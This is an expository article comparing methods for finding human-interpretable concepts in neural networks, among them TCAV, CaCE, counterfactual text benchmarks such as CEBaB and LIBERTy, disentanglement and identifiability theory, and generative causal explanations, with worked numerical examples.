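# Discovering human-interpretable concepts in deep networks: causal and disentanglement-based methods compared

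## What counts as a concept, and why finding one is hard

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes at an internal layer for a given input are its activations. Training adjusts the network's weights to produce the right outputs, but nobody assigns the activations a meaning in advance. Concept discovery is the search for properties that a network represents or uses and that a person could name, such as shape, sentiment or verb tense. Researchers look for these properties to explain a network's predictions, and sometimes to change its behaviour.

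The field has no agreed definition of a concept. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) observe that methods differ on what a concept is, how a network represents it and how it bears on a prediction. An image of a heart near the left edge is enough to show the disagreement. It comes from *dSprites* (2017), by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, a collection of 737,280 small, computer-generated black-and-white images. Each image contains one shape, and six settings completely determine the image: colour (always white), shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), orientation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs exactly once, without noise.

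### Three meanings of "on the left"

"On the left" can mean the program that drew the picture gave horizontal position a low value. Horizontal position is then a generative factor, a variable in the process that produced the data. Its value is set before any network processes the image.

The word "concept" can also mean a pattern in a network's activations. To find one, a researcher feeds a trained network a set of images with, for example, the object on the left and a set of random images, then fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is a concept direction. *FastCAV* (2025) uses this method: the user defines the concept by choosing example images, and the network counts as having learned it at a given layer if the boundary separates the groups well. Kůr and colleagues use separate notation for the two meanings. A concept is a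 function that gives every input a number between 0 and 1. An extractor is a function that computes such a number from activations, and whether it agrees with the concept has to be tested.

In the last, causal meaning, a property is a concept for a network if changing that property changes the output. We can test "on the left" by sliding the heart to the right and keeping everything else the same. A network that names shapes should output "heart" either way, but the output of a network that sorts objects by side should flip. "On the left" is therefore a concept for the sorting network and not for the naming one, although both receive the same image.

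Something can be a concept in one of these senses but not another, even in a network small enough to check by hand. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It outputs only the second. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Reading the first hidden value recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that value from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

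A trained network can encode a property without using it. Researchers often look for a property with a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used controlled synthetic tests to show that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task does not need it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased a property from a language model's representation, measured the effect on its word predictions, and found that high probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still warns that later layers may never use what a probe can read.

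Generative factors can also differ from the concepts people name. The dSprites program has 32 horizontal positions but no setting called "left", so a person who uses the word must decide which positions count. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* that this mismatch is normal. Outside synthetic data, nobody knows the true generating process, so annotators label the variation they perceive.

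### Where the pictures come from

Methods that begin with generative factors assume that data arise in two steps. Some process draws a list of factor values z, and then a rule g turns z into an observation, x = g(z). Many versions also allow noise in the second step. For dSprites, z is the list of six settings and g is the drawing program. For photographs, g is unknown and z is unobserved, so the entries of z are latent variables. The task is to invert g, recovering z from x. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate tracks only one factor.

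The usual starting point is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It has two networks. For each coordinate of a short code, the encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from the image. The code is then a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. From this code the decoder tries to rebuild the image. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

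E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives the original image high probability. The second is a regularisation term that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to compare the encoder's distribution q(z | x) with a fixed prior p(z), usually independent standard normals. For a single coordinate, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a coordinate with those values for every image carries no information about the image. Encoding information therefore adds a penalty, and a coordinate is worth using only if it improves reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

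This objective rewards accurate reconstruction of pixels and does not refer to hearts or sides. Kazhdan and colleagues point out that factors causing large variation in the input, which they call "loud", have more effect on the reconstruction loss, so the model learns them earlier. Most disentanglement methods keep the VAE and add terms to its objective.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The causal meaning of a concept is defined using structural causal models and interventions. A structural causal model is a directed graph of variables with a rule for how each variable arises from its direct causes. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the rule for a latent factor as z_j = m_j(parents of z_j, ε_j), where the noise terms ε_j are independent of each other. An intervention, written do(C = c), replaces the rule for C with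 the fixed value c and leaves all the other rules unchanged.

In dSprites, no factor depends on another. Suppose instead that half of the objects in a dataset are on the left, and that hearts make up 90 per cent of the left-hand objects and 10 per cent of the right-hand ones, with squares making up the rest. The graph now has an arrow from position to shape. A network receives these images and outputs "left" exactly when the object is on the left, whatever its shape.

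Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about such a system into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer about y from observing x, P(y | x). Among the hearts, the network outputs "left" 90 per cent of the time, so shape looks highly relevant. Intervention concerns what happens to y when somebody sets x, P(y | do(x)). If we redraw every object as a heart without moving it, the network outputs "left" 50 per cent of the time. If we redraw them all as squares, the figure is again 50 per cent, so shape has no effect. Given the causal graph, we can also calculate this answer from the original collection by averaging over positions at their overall frequency (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5). But the graph is an assumption that somebody has to supply. Pearl argues that passive observation alone cannot settle a question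 about intervention, however large the dataset.

A counterfactual describes how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. For example, a network output "left" for an image of a heart on the left. Would the output have been the same if the shape had been a square? In dSprites, one can check this directly because the dataset includes the image with a square and the other five settings unchanged. Photographs don't come with such matching images, so a model has to generate them.

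In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same ladder to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, we can claim that refusal is decodable there. If overwriting those activations changes refusals, we can make the stronger claim that this edit affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often describe associations as if they were interventional or counterfactual results. The complaint seems fair, given how well probes predict properties that networks don't use.

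### Why more data does not help

A different obstacle to recovering generative factors is that the model may not be identifiable, which even unlimited data cannot fix. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the failure with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives about 69 per cent heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two programs.

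In practice, researchers accept a weaker standard. They call factors identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, typically reordering the factors and rescaling each one. For example, a method can put position in any coordinate and measure it in different units, as long as it doesn't mix position with size.

Mixing is exactly what the data permit. Let z₁ be the heart's horizontal position and z₂ its size, both standardised, and suppose that the two are independent standard normal variables. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

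u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (var z₁ − var z₂)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normals. A second generator that first rotates u back into z and then applies g produces the same images with the same probabilities.

The two descriptions still differ in what they treat as one factor. For a heart of average size one unit left of centre, z = (−1, 0), raising z₁ moves the heart right. Raising u₁ by one unit while holding u₂ fixed increases z₁ by 0.71 and decreases z₂ by 0.71, so the heart moves right and shrinks. Few people would have a word for that combined change. Yet a VAE with a standard normal prior can fit the images equally well with either pair of axes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and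 colleagues, 2019) shows that the same problem affects any model whose prior does not depend on an additional observed variable.

The same problem arises even when the distribution is not round like the normal. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. One such map stretches each factor until it is standard normal, rotates the result, and undoes the stretch. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the old factors is then entangled with respect to the new ones, and the images provide no basis for choosing between the two sets. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A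 Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that infinite data would not change this.

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To see whether existing methods did exploit it, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained on average 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. This is arguably a bigger problem for practitioners than the theorem, because one of the 50 models may well be good, but they would not know which.

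### What breaks the tie

Labelling the horizontal position in some of the images rules out the rotated axes, but this approach can require many labels. Kazhdan and colleagues tested VAEs trained with weak supervision and concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts first and compute the final answer from those. Even on simple synthetic images, both needed labels on almost 40 per cent of the training points to exceed 60 per cent average accuracy on the concepts.

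A label can also help without naming any factor. Khemakhem and colleagues require only an extra observed variable, such as a class or a time index. This variable must change the distribution of the factors but leave them independent within each class. Suppose that in one class of images position has variance 4 and size has variance 1. Within that class, u₁ and u₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the assumption rules them out.

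Paired examples can help a method choose between the original and rotated axes. If two images differ only in position, one coordinate changes between them in the original axes and both change in the rotated axes, so a method that prefers few changes will choose the original ones. However, the pairs have to contain the right variation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of text in which sentiment and topic always change together, where the method recovers a quantity that is neither sentiment nor topic. Intervening on the factors themselves provides similar evidence but requires access to the generating process, as with a simulator.

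The remaining option is to restrict g. If g is linear and the factors are independent and not normal, the factors are identifiable, a result that underlies independent component analysis. This is roughly because a sum of independent variables is closer to normal than its parts, so the true axes are those along which the data look least normal. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this no longer works if g can be any nonlinear function. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) takes an intermediate approach that needs no labels. It restricts both the generator and the prior, which it assumes is a mixture of normal distributions. When the mixture has a single component, as in a standard VAE, the guarantee holds only up to an affine map, so it does not rule out a 45-degree rotation of the factors.

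Methods differ in what counts as a concept, which may be a factor behind the data, a pattern in activations, or something whose change alters the output. They also differ in what they require, such as labels, pairs, interventions or an assumption about g that may be false, and in how many concepts they have actually found. That number is often smaller than the theory would allow. Much of the testing uses dSprites, where only five factors vary, or the *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018) of Burgess and Kim, usually called Shapes3D, whose 480,000 images cover every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. A method tested only on these two datasets has recovered at most six factors at a time, however many coordinates its code has. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, return far longer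 lists, but a dictionary entry counts as a concept only after somebody has checked what it represents.

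## Testing the influence of named concepts with TCAV and CaCE

The most direct methods start with a named concept and test whether a network uses it. The two best known are TCAV, which nudges the network's activations along a concept direction, and CaCE, which changes the concept in the input and compares the outputs.

### TCAV step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose a user wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The user trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for photographs of striped things from its activations for random photographs. The concept direction is the unit vector v perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

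Next, the user takes the zebra photographs. Let a be the activations for one of them, and let h(a) be the network's raw score for "zebra" before it converts scores to probabilities. The directional derivative measures how fast that score changes when the activations move a tiny step towards "striped":

S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

Suppose there are only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so the size of S doesn't affect it. A network that barely responds to stripes can therefore get the same TCAV score as one that depends on them heavily, if S is positive equally often.

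Any two sets of images will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Meaningless directions score 0.5 on average, because swapping two random sets reverses v and therefore every sign. At one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the test filtered it out. For closely related concepts, such as brown and black hair, the user can replace the random images with examples of the rival concept to get a direction that separates the two.

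TCAV requires no retraining and can test concepts that are not among the network's labels. In the classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". With only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they showed that arms mattered more for recognising dumbbells than the other concepts tested did. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease scored high for the mild grade. This fitted the network's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate.

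The plausibility of these findings is only weak evidence for TCAV, so Kim and colleagues also tested it on a case where the answer was approximately known. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. A network that relies on the picture should still do well when the captions are removed. By this test, all four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it varied with the captions' accuracy. TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who saw saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, correctly picked the more important concept, picture or caption, only 52 per cent of the time. The experiment is good evidence for TCAV, though it covers just these two concepts, and the caption examples had their other pixels shuffled, which removed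 the picture.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, object that a concept need not be linearly separable at every layer, because early layers may not yet have abstracted it and late layers may have merged it into something else. They also point out that a gradient describes only a very small step and can mislead about larger ones. A high score for "lab coat" and "doctor" also does not show whether the network classifies everyone in a lab coat as a doctor or requires a lab coat to output "doctor".

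### The brown cats

A more serious problem arises when the examples of a concept share some other property. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 for a brown animal and 0 for any other, and that 90 per cent of the cats in a dataset are brown but only 10 per cent of the other animals are. The imbalance comes from how somebody chose the photographs, not from any effect of species on colour. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a similar case with white cats and black dogs.

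The average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for other animals, a difference of 0.8. An intervention gives a different result, as with the hearts on the left. If half of the animals are cats and we keep every animal's colour the same, the average output is 0.5 whether we make all of them cats or none of them, so the causal effect of "cat" is 0.

TCAV can give a misleading score when a concept is correlated with another feature, because the direction it learns can mix the two. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the first equal to 1 for a cat and the second equal to 1 for a brown animal. The cat images average (1, 0.9) and the counterexamples average (0, 0.1). A simple linear classifier that uses the vector between these averages has the direction (1, 0.8), which points partly towards brown. If the network's output rises only with the second activation, a step in this direction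 raises the output for every image, so the TCAV score for "cat" is 1. Repeating the procedure 500 times with new counterexamples would not help, because the cat images would still be mostly brown. Choosing cats and other animals with the same mix of colours would solve the problem, but the user would first have to suspect that colour was affecting the score.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define influence so that the brown cats give the right answer. They assume that concepts such as objects, lighting and background jointly cause an image I, and that the image alone determines the classifier's output f(I). For a concept C that is either present or absent,

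CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Both averages are taken over the images that the generative process produces when C is set by intervention. The definition assumes that one can change C without changing any other concept, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on whether concepts that C influences are held fixed. If being a cat did cause an animal to be brown, and colour were allowed to change with species, the effect of "cat" would be 0.8, although the classifier would still respond only to colour.

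When a program draws the images, a researcher can compute CaCE exactly by redrawing each one with only the concept changed. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder also receive the class and concept labels. For the decoder-only estimate, they draw a random code, decode it once with C = 1 and once with C = 0, and average the difference in the classifier's output over many codes. For the encoder–decoder estimate, they encode a real image, decode it with the concept label flipped, and compare the classifier's output on the result with its output on the original.

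Goyal and colleagues tested both estimates on images where they knew the true effect. In one dataset, each image shows a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its color, red or green. Another dataset contains photographs of bathrooms and showers, and the concept is an object pasted into some of them. They could lead the classifier to rely on the concept by making it more common in one class.

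| Data, and share of each class with the concept | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder–decoder | Difference in average output | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
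| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

A TCAV score is a share of images, not a change in output, so the difference between 1.00 and 0.58 is not a failure. The first row is a more serious problem for TCAV, because the classifier there did not use colour at all and TCAV still gave 0.76. In another version of the experiment, 90 per cent of horizontal bars and 10 per cent of vertical bars were red. The network again learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

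The decoder-only estimate is always close to the true value, but the encoder–decoder estimate is sometimes far below it. In the third row, the decoder-only estimate is 0.44 and the encoder–decoder estimate is 0.04, although both come from the same kind of generative model. Without the true value, a researcher would have little reason to prefer either estimate. The two agreed much better on coloured handwritten digits, where both were within 0.005 of true effects between 0.058 and 0.094. No true value exists for blond hair in celebrity photographs, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, a different image generator. When 99 per cent of the women and 1 per cent of the men in the training photographs were blond, the StarGAN estimate was 0.523, the decoder-only estimate was 0.585, and the encoder–decoder estimate was 0.513.

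Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks to catch bad estimates when the true effect is unknown. The class label should have a large effect, and a meaningless random label should have almost none. On the digits, the class label's effect was 0.152, out of a possible maximum of about 0.2, and the random label's was 0.003. Failing either check is a strong warning, but passing both doesn't prove that the generative model changes only the intended concept. If most training images with bicycles also contain cars, a model used to add a bicycle may add a car too. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili therefore argue that CaCE needs either highly controllable data or very accurate generative models, and that researchers may have neither.

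### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

For text, people can make the change by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them so that one aspect of the meal changed and everything else stayed the same. The four aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, a worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one without changing the comments on the food. The result was 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

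These pairs make it possible to measure a concept's effect on a single prediction, which is a sentiment classifier's output on the edited review minus its output on the original. This effect is a vector with one entry per star rating. An explanation method has to predict the vector without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between the predicted and measured vectors.

The pairs also show where a classifier responds differently from human readers. On average, changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the human rating by 1.84 stars and raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues had trained on the reviews, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42 stars, so BERT gave service more weight than people did.

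Abraham and colleagues compared TCAV and five other methods with a simple baseline. To predict how better service would change the classifier's output on a review, the baseline finds another real review with good service and the same labels for food, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output on the original review from its output on the other one. The baseline uses no activations or gradients, but it did best overall at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. Only two of the other methods, INLP and S-Learner, matched the best result on any of the three distance measures. INLP erases a concept from the activations by repeatedly removing the directions that predict it. S-Learner fits a simple regression from the concept labels to the classifier's outputs.

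The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV. Abraham and colleagues had to adapt it, since its usual score describes a whole class rather than a single text. The baseline also used information about whether service had improved or worsened, which TCAV lacked. Part of the gap therefore reflects this difference in information. Still, looking up a similar review worked very well for such a simple method, which counts against the more elaborate ones.

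### When language models write the counterfactuals

Paying people to rewrite thousands of texts is expensive, but language models can now do the rewriting. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a CEBaB review while holding the confounding aspects fixed, then used the rewritten review to predict the effect of the change on a classifier's output. Over 24 kinds of change and five classifiers, the average error was 0.30 when the prompt included a few examples, compared with 0.58 for the matching baseline from CEBaB and 0.66 for picking a random review with the new value of the aspect. A small model trained on CEBaB's human edits did slightly better, with an error of 0.28.

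By 2023, model-written edits had clearly beaten the simple baseline. Gat and colleagues saw similar patterns in a new dataset of opinions on topics such as abortion and climate change. But GPT-4 wrote that dataset's reference texts, so the test partly measured whether one language model edits like another.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that CEBaB has a similar weakness. People and language models both edit a text as little as possible when changing it, so a model can score well by imitating human editors, whether or not its edits reflect how the concepts influence each other. To avoid this, they wrote the causal model themselves. It covers three kinds of text, and a classifier predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from medical forum posts, and quality from job applicants' personal statements.

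In the nurse data, for instance, age and tenure each have three bands, numbered 0 to 2. Tenure is 0.8 × age plus random noise, rounded and kept within that range. A nurse in the youngest band with a noise value of 0.1 has a tenure of round(0.1) = 0, which means 4 to 9 years in the job. Moving her to the oldest band with the same noise changes her tenure to round(1.7) = 2, or 20 to 25 years. GPT-4o then rewrites the interview from the new values, using the same background details and outline, with randomness switched off. The counterfactual is exact by construction because GPT-4o is part of the process that defines the data. Unlike in Goyal and colleagues' definition, changing one concept also affects the concepts it causes.

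On these data the ranking of 2023 reversed. Toker and colleagues tested each method on five classifiers and averaged the results over the three datasets. Edits by the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the simple matching baseline. The best method, with an error of 0.34, also looked for similar texts, but judged similarity with a language model trained to predict the same outcome as the classifier. Toker and colleagues also measured how often each method correctly ordered the effects of two changes. The best matching method was right 74 per cent of the time and the edits 49 per cent, about the same as guessing.

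CEBaB's original result has therefore held in part. Matching still beats methods that work on concept directions or erase concepts. It also beats model-written edits when the reference is an explicit causal model, but not when the reference is a human edit. Some of the winning method's lead probably comes from judging similarity with a model that resembles the classifier under study. It uses DeBERTa, and its error was 0.16 when the classifier was also a DeBERTa model but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. The edits had an error of 0.58 on GPT-4o, so the gap there was much smaller. Gemini also had not seen the numerical rules that determine how strongly tenure depends on age, whereas matching uses texts that those rules produced.

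TCAV's concept directions did poorly in the same study. Toker and colleagues used them in ConceptSHAP, which measures a concept's importance by its average contribution when combined with different sets of other concepts. ConceptSHAP put two concepts in the right order of overall effect 44 per cent of the time for the nurse interviews, 33 per cent for the medical posts and 45 per cent for the job applications, all below chance. The best matching method scored between 78 and 88 per cent, although that average covers five classifiers and ConceptSHAP's covers only three.

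Human readers found only 94 per cent of the intended concept values in the texts, and only 85 per cent in the job applications. The data can still be used to measure a model's sensitivity to a concept directly, without an explanation method. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, used without further training, respond less to race, gender and age than classifiers trained on the data, and they suspect that the developers' safety training is the reason. The figures for GPT-4o are more mixed, since changing a nurse's race moved its predictions by 0.72 (the summed absolute change in the class probabilities), more than for any of the other four models.

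### One concept at a time

TCAV is easy to extend to a new concept, which may need only a few dozen example images and no change to the network. CaCE takes far more work, because every image used to train the generative model needs a concept label, and the model has to change that concept without altering the others. Each of Goyal and colleagues' tests with a known answer involved a single concept. CEBaB has four, and the three LIBERTy datasets have seven or eight each. The definitions allow a researcher to test hundreds of concepts, but none of these studies checked nearly that many against a known effect.

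The cost of labels is a limitation, as Yeh and colleagues note, and a list of named concepts can also miss what matters most. They illustrate the second problem with a model that outputs whether an odd number of its m inputs are on, where each input is a fair coin flip. If the inputs are the concepts, someone who knows all m can predict the output perfectly, but someone who knows all but one can do no better than guess. TCAV and CaCE would not reveal the missing concept, because both test only concepts the user has named. Finding it would take a method that learns latent factors without labels or factorises the activations automatically, and someone would then have to interpret the result.

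## Learning latent factors that change a classifier's output

A user who has no list of concepts can use a generative model to find some. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train a VAE on unlabelled images and encourage some of its latent variables to affect the output of an existing classifier. The method requires the classifier's class probabilities and their gradients with respect to the input, but no concept labels or activations.

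The latent variables form two groups. Training pushes the K variables in α to influence the classifier's output Y, while the L variables in β only help the decoder g to reproduce the data. The decoder should maximise

C(α, Y) + λ D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

C measures how much α influences Y. D is high when the generated images, as a group, resemble the real ones; in a VAE, the usual training objective serves as D. λ is the weight on D. Without D, the decoder could change the classifier's output by generating images unlike any in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a loan applicant that he would have got the loan if he had made a negative number of late payments.

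After training, the user varies one coordinate of α, keeps the others fixed, and decodes the results into a row of images called a latent traversal. The user then tries to work out from the images what the coordinate changes, though the objective doesn't guarantee that the change is one people have a name for.

### Information flow

One candidate for C is mutual information, I(α; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | α), which measures how much knowing α reduces the entropy H, or uncertainty, of the output Y. However, mutual information only measures association. For the earlier network that sorts objects by side, with hearts mostly on the left, shape and output share 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, although changing the shape does not affect the output.

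Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replaced the observed distributions with interventional ones. For discrete variables, the information flow from U to V is

I(U → V) = Σ_u p(u) Σ_v p(v | do(u)) log [ p(v | do(u)) / Σ_u′ p(u′) p(v | do(u′)) ].

The fraction compares the outputs after an intervention sets U to u with the outputs averaged over all settings of U. In the example, the network outputs "left" half the time after either intervention on shape. The fraction is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and no information flows from shape to output.

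O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume a graph in which α and β are independent, both have arrows to the image, and the image has an arrow to Y. Since α has no causes in this graph, setting it to a value gives the same distribution of Y as observing that value, so p(Y | do(α)) = p(Y | α). With this substitution, the denominator in the formula becomes p(Y), and the formula reduces to the ordinary mutual information between α and Y. C can then be estimated by sampling. At each training step, the program draws 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each, decodes all 2,500 combinations, and averages the classifier's probabilities. If α and β had a common cause, the substitution would fail. *OrphicX* (2022), which explains classifiers of graphs, combines information flow with the backdoor adjustment, the same kind of averaging that gave the right answer for the hearts.

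Unlike the average difference in CaCE, information flow can detect a factor's effect even when the output doesn't steadily rise or fall with that factor. If a classifier outputs 1 for very small and very large hearts and 0 for the rest, comparing the smallest with the largest gives an effect of 0, but the information flow from size is positive. Information flow can still miss interactions between α and β, because C averages over β. If the output depends only on whether two on–off factors agree, C is 1 bit when both factors are in α but 0 when one is in α and the other in β.

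### What α learns from a linear classifier

One can calculate the best α exactly in a simple case where the data have two independent standard normal coordinates, the heart's horizontal position and its size. A VAE can fit the data equally well with these axes or with the same axes rotated by 45 degrees, but a classifier's output can determine which axes to use.

Let the decoder be linear, x = w_α α + w_β β, with a little noise that the formulas below ignore. The classifier outputs 1 with probability Φ(a · x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and a is perpendicular to the decision boundary. By symmetry, the classifier gives both outputs equally often overall, whatever the directions w_α and w_β. H(Y) is therefore constant, and C is highest when α leaves the least uncertainty about Y. For a given value α = t,

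p(Y = 1 | α = t) = Φ( t (a · w_α) / √(1 + (a · w_β)²) ).

The further this probability is from one half, the less uncertainty remains. The best choice makes a · w_α as large as possible, so w_α points along a, and makes a · w_β zero, so β moves the image parallel to the boundary. For example, let a = (3, 0), so that only position matters. If w_α is the position axis, α = 1 gives output 1 with probability Φ(3), or 99.9 per cent. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the probability is only 82 per cent. D also favours perpendicular directions, because the data are equally spread in every direction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove the result for any number of dimensions and any positive λ.

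In this example, α is a named concept only because the classifier uses one. If the vector a pointed along (1, −1), the classifier would output 1 for objects that are far to the right for their size. The best α would then describe the classifier correctly, but it would be the nameless change from earlier, in which the heart moves right and shrinks. If the classifier's weighted sum had ten properties, the best α would still be a single factor that changes all ten at once.

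### Choosing λ and the number of factors

The two parts of the objective can also conflict. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show this with an "and" classifier, which might output 1 only for hearts that are both large and on the right. Its probability of output 1 is σ(a₁ · x) × σ(a₂ · x), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1 and a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. With two variables in α and none in β, C alone pulls the directions of both variables towards the diagonal between a₁ and a₂, along which the output changes most. The two factors then duplicate each other, and the generated data no longer cover the real range of positions and sizes. Raising λ moves the two directions apart towards a right angle.

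Even if the two factors are at a right angle, they need not correspond to "large" and "on the right". C depends on α as a whole, so rotating the axes within α doesn't change it. D doesn't change either, because a standard normal prior is rotationally symmetric. The details of VAE training may favour one pair of axes, but for reasons unrelated to whether people have names for them.

To choose K, L and λ, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start with no causal factors and train only for D, adding variables to β until D stops improving. They then move one variable from β to α and raise λ until D is close to its earlier value. They repeat this until C stops improving, and keep the settings from just before that point.

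Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found this procedure too vague to follow without further assumptions because it does not define when a value has stopped improving or is close enough. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, they used their version of the procedure to select one causal factor, nine others and λ = 0.001, compared with the original settings of one, seven and 0.05. The results hardly differed, so the exact values may not matter much on easy data.

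The stopping rule also means that the number of factors, K, is not a count of the concepts a classifier uses. C cannot exceed log M for a classifier with M classes, so adding factors can barely increase C once it is near that limit. For the linear classifier with ten properties, C stops improving at K = 1.

### Digits and clothes

The main tests used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). For the classifier of 3s and 8s, which was 99.6 per cent accurate, varying the single causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits. The other seven factors changed properties such as slant and stroke thickness without affecting the output. Saliency maps cannot separate the loops from the stroke thickness, because both involve the same pixels. In another test on 1s, 4s and 9s, with two causal and two other factors, varying one causal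 factor gradually closed the top of a 4 until it became a 9.

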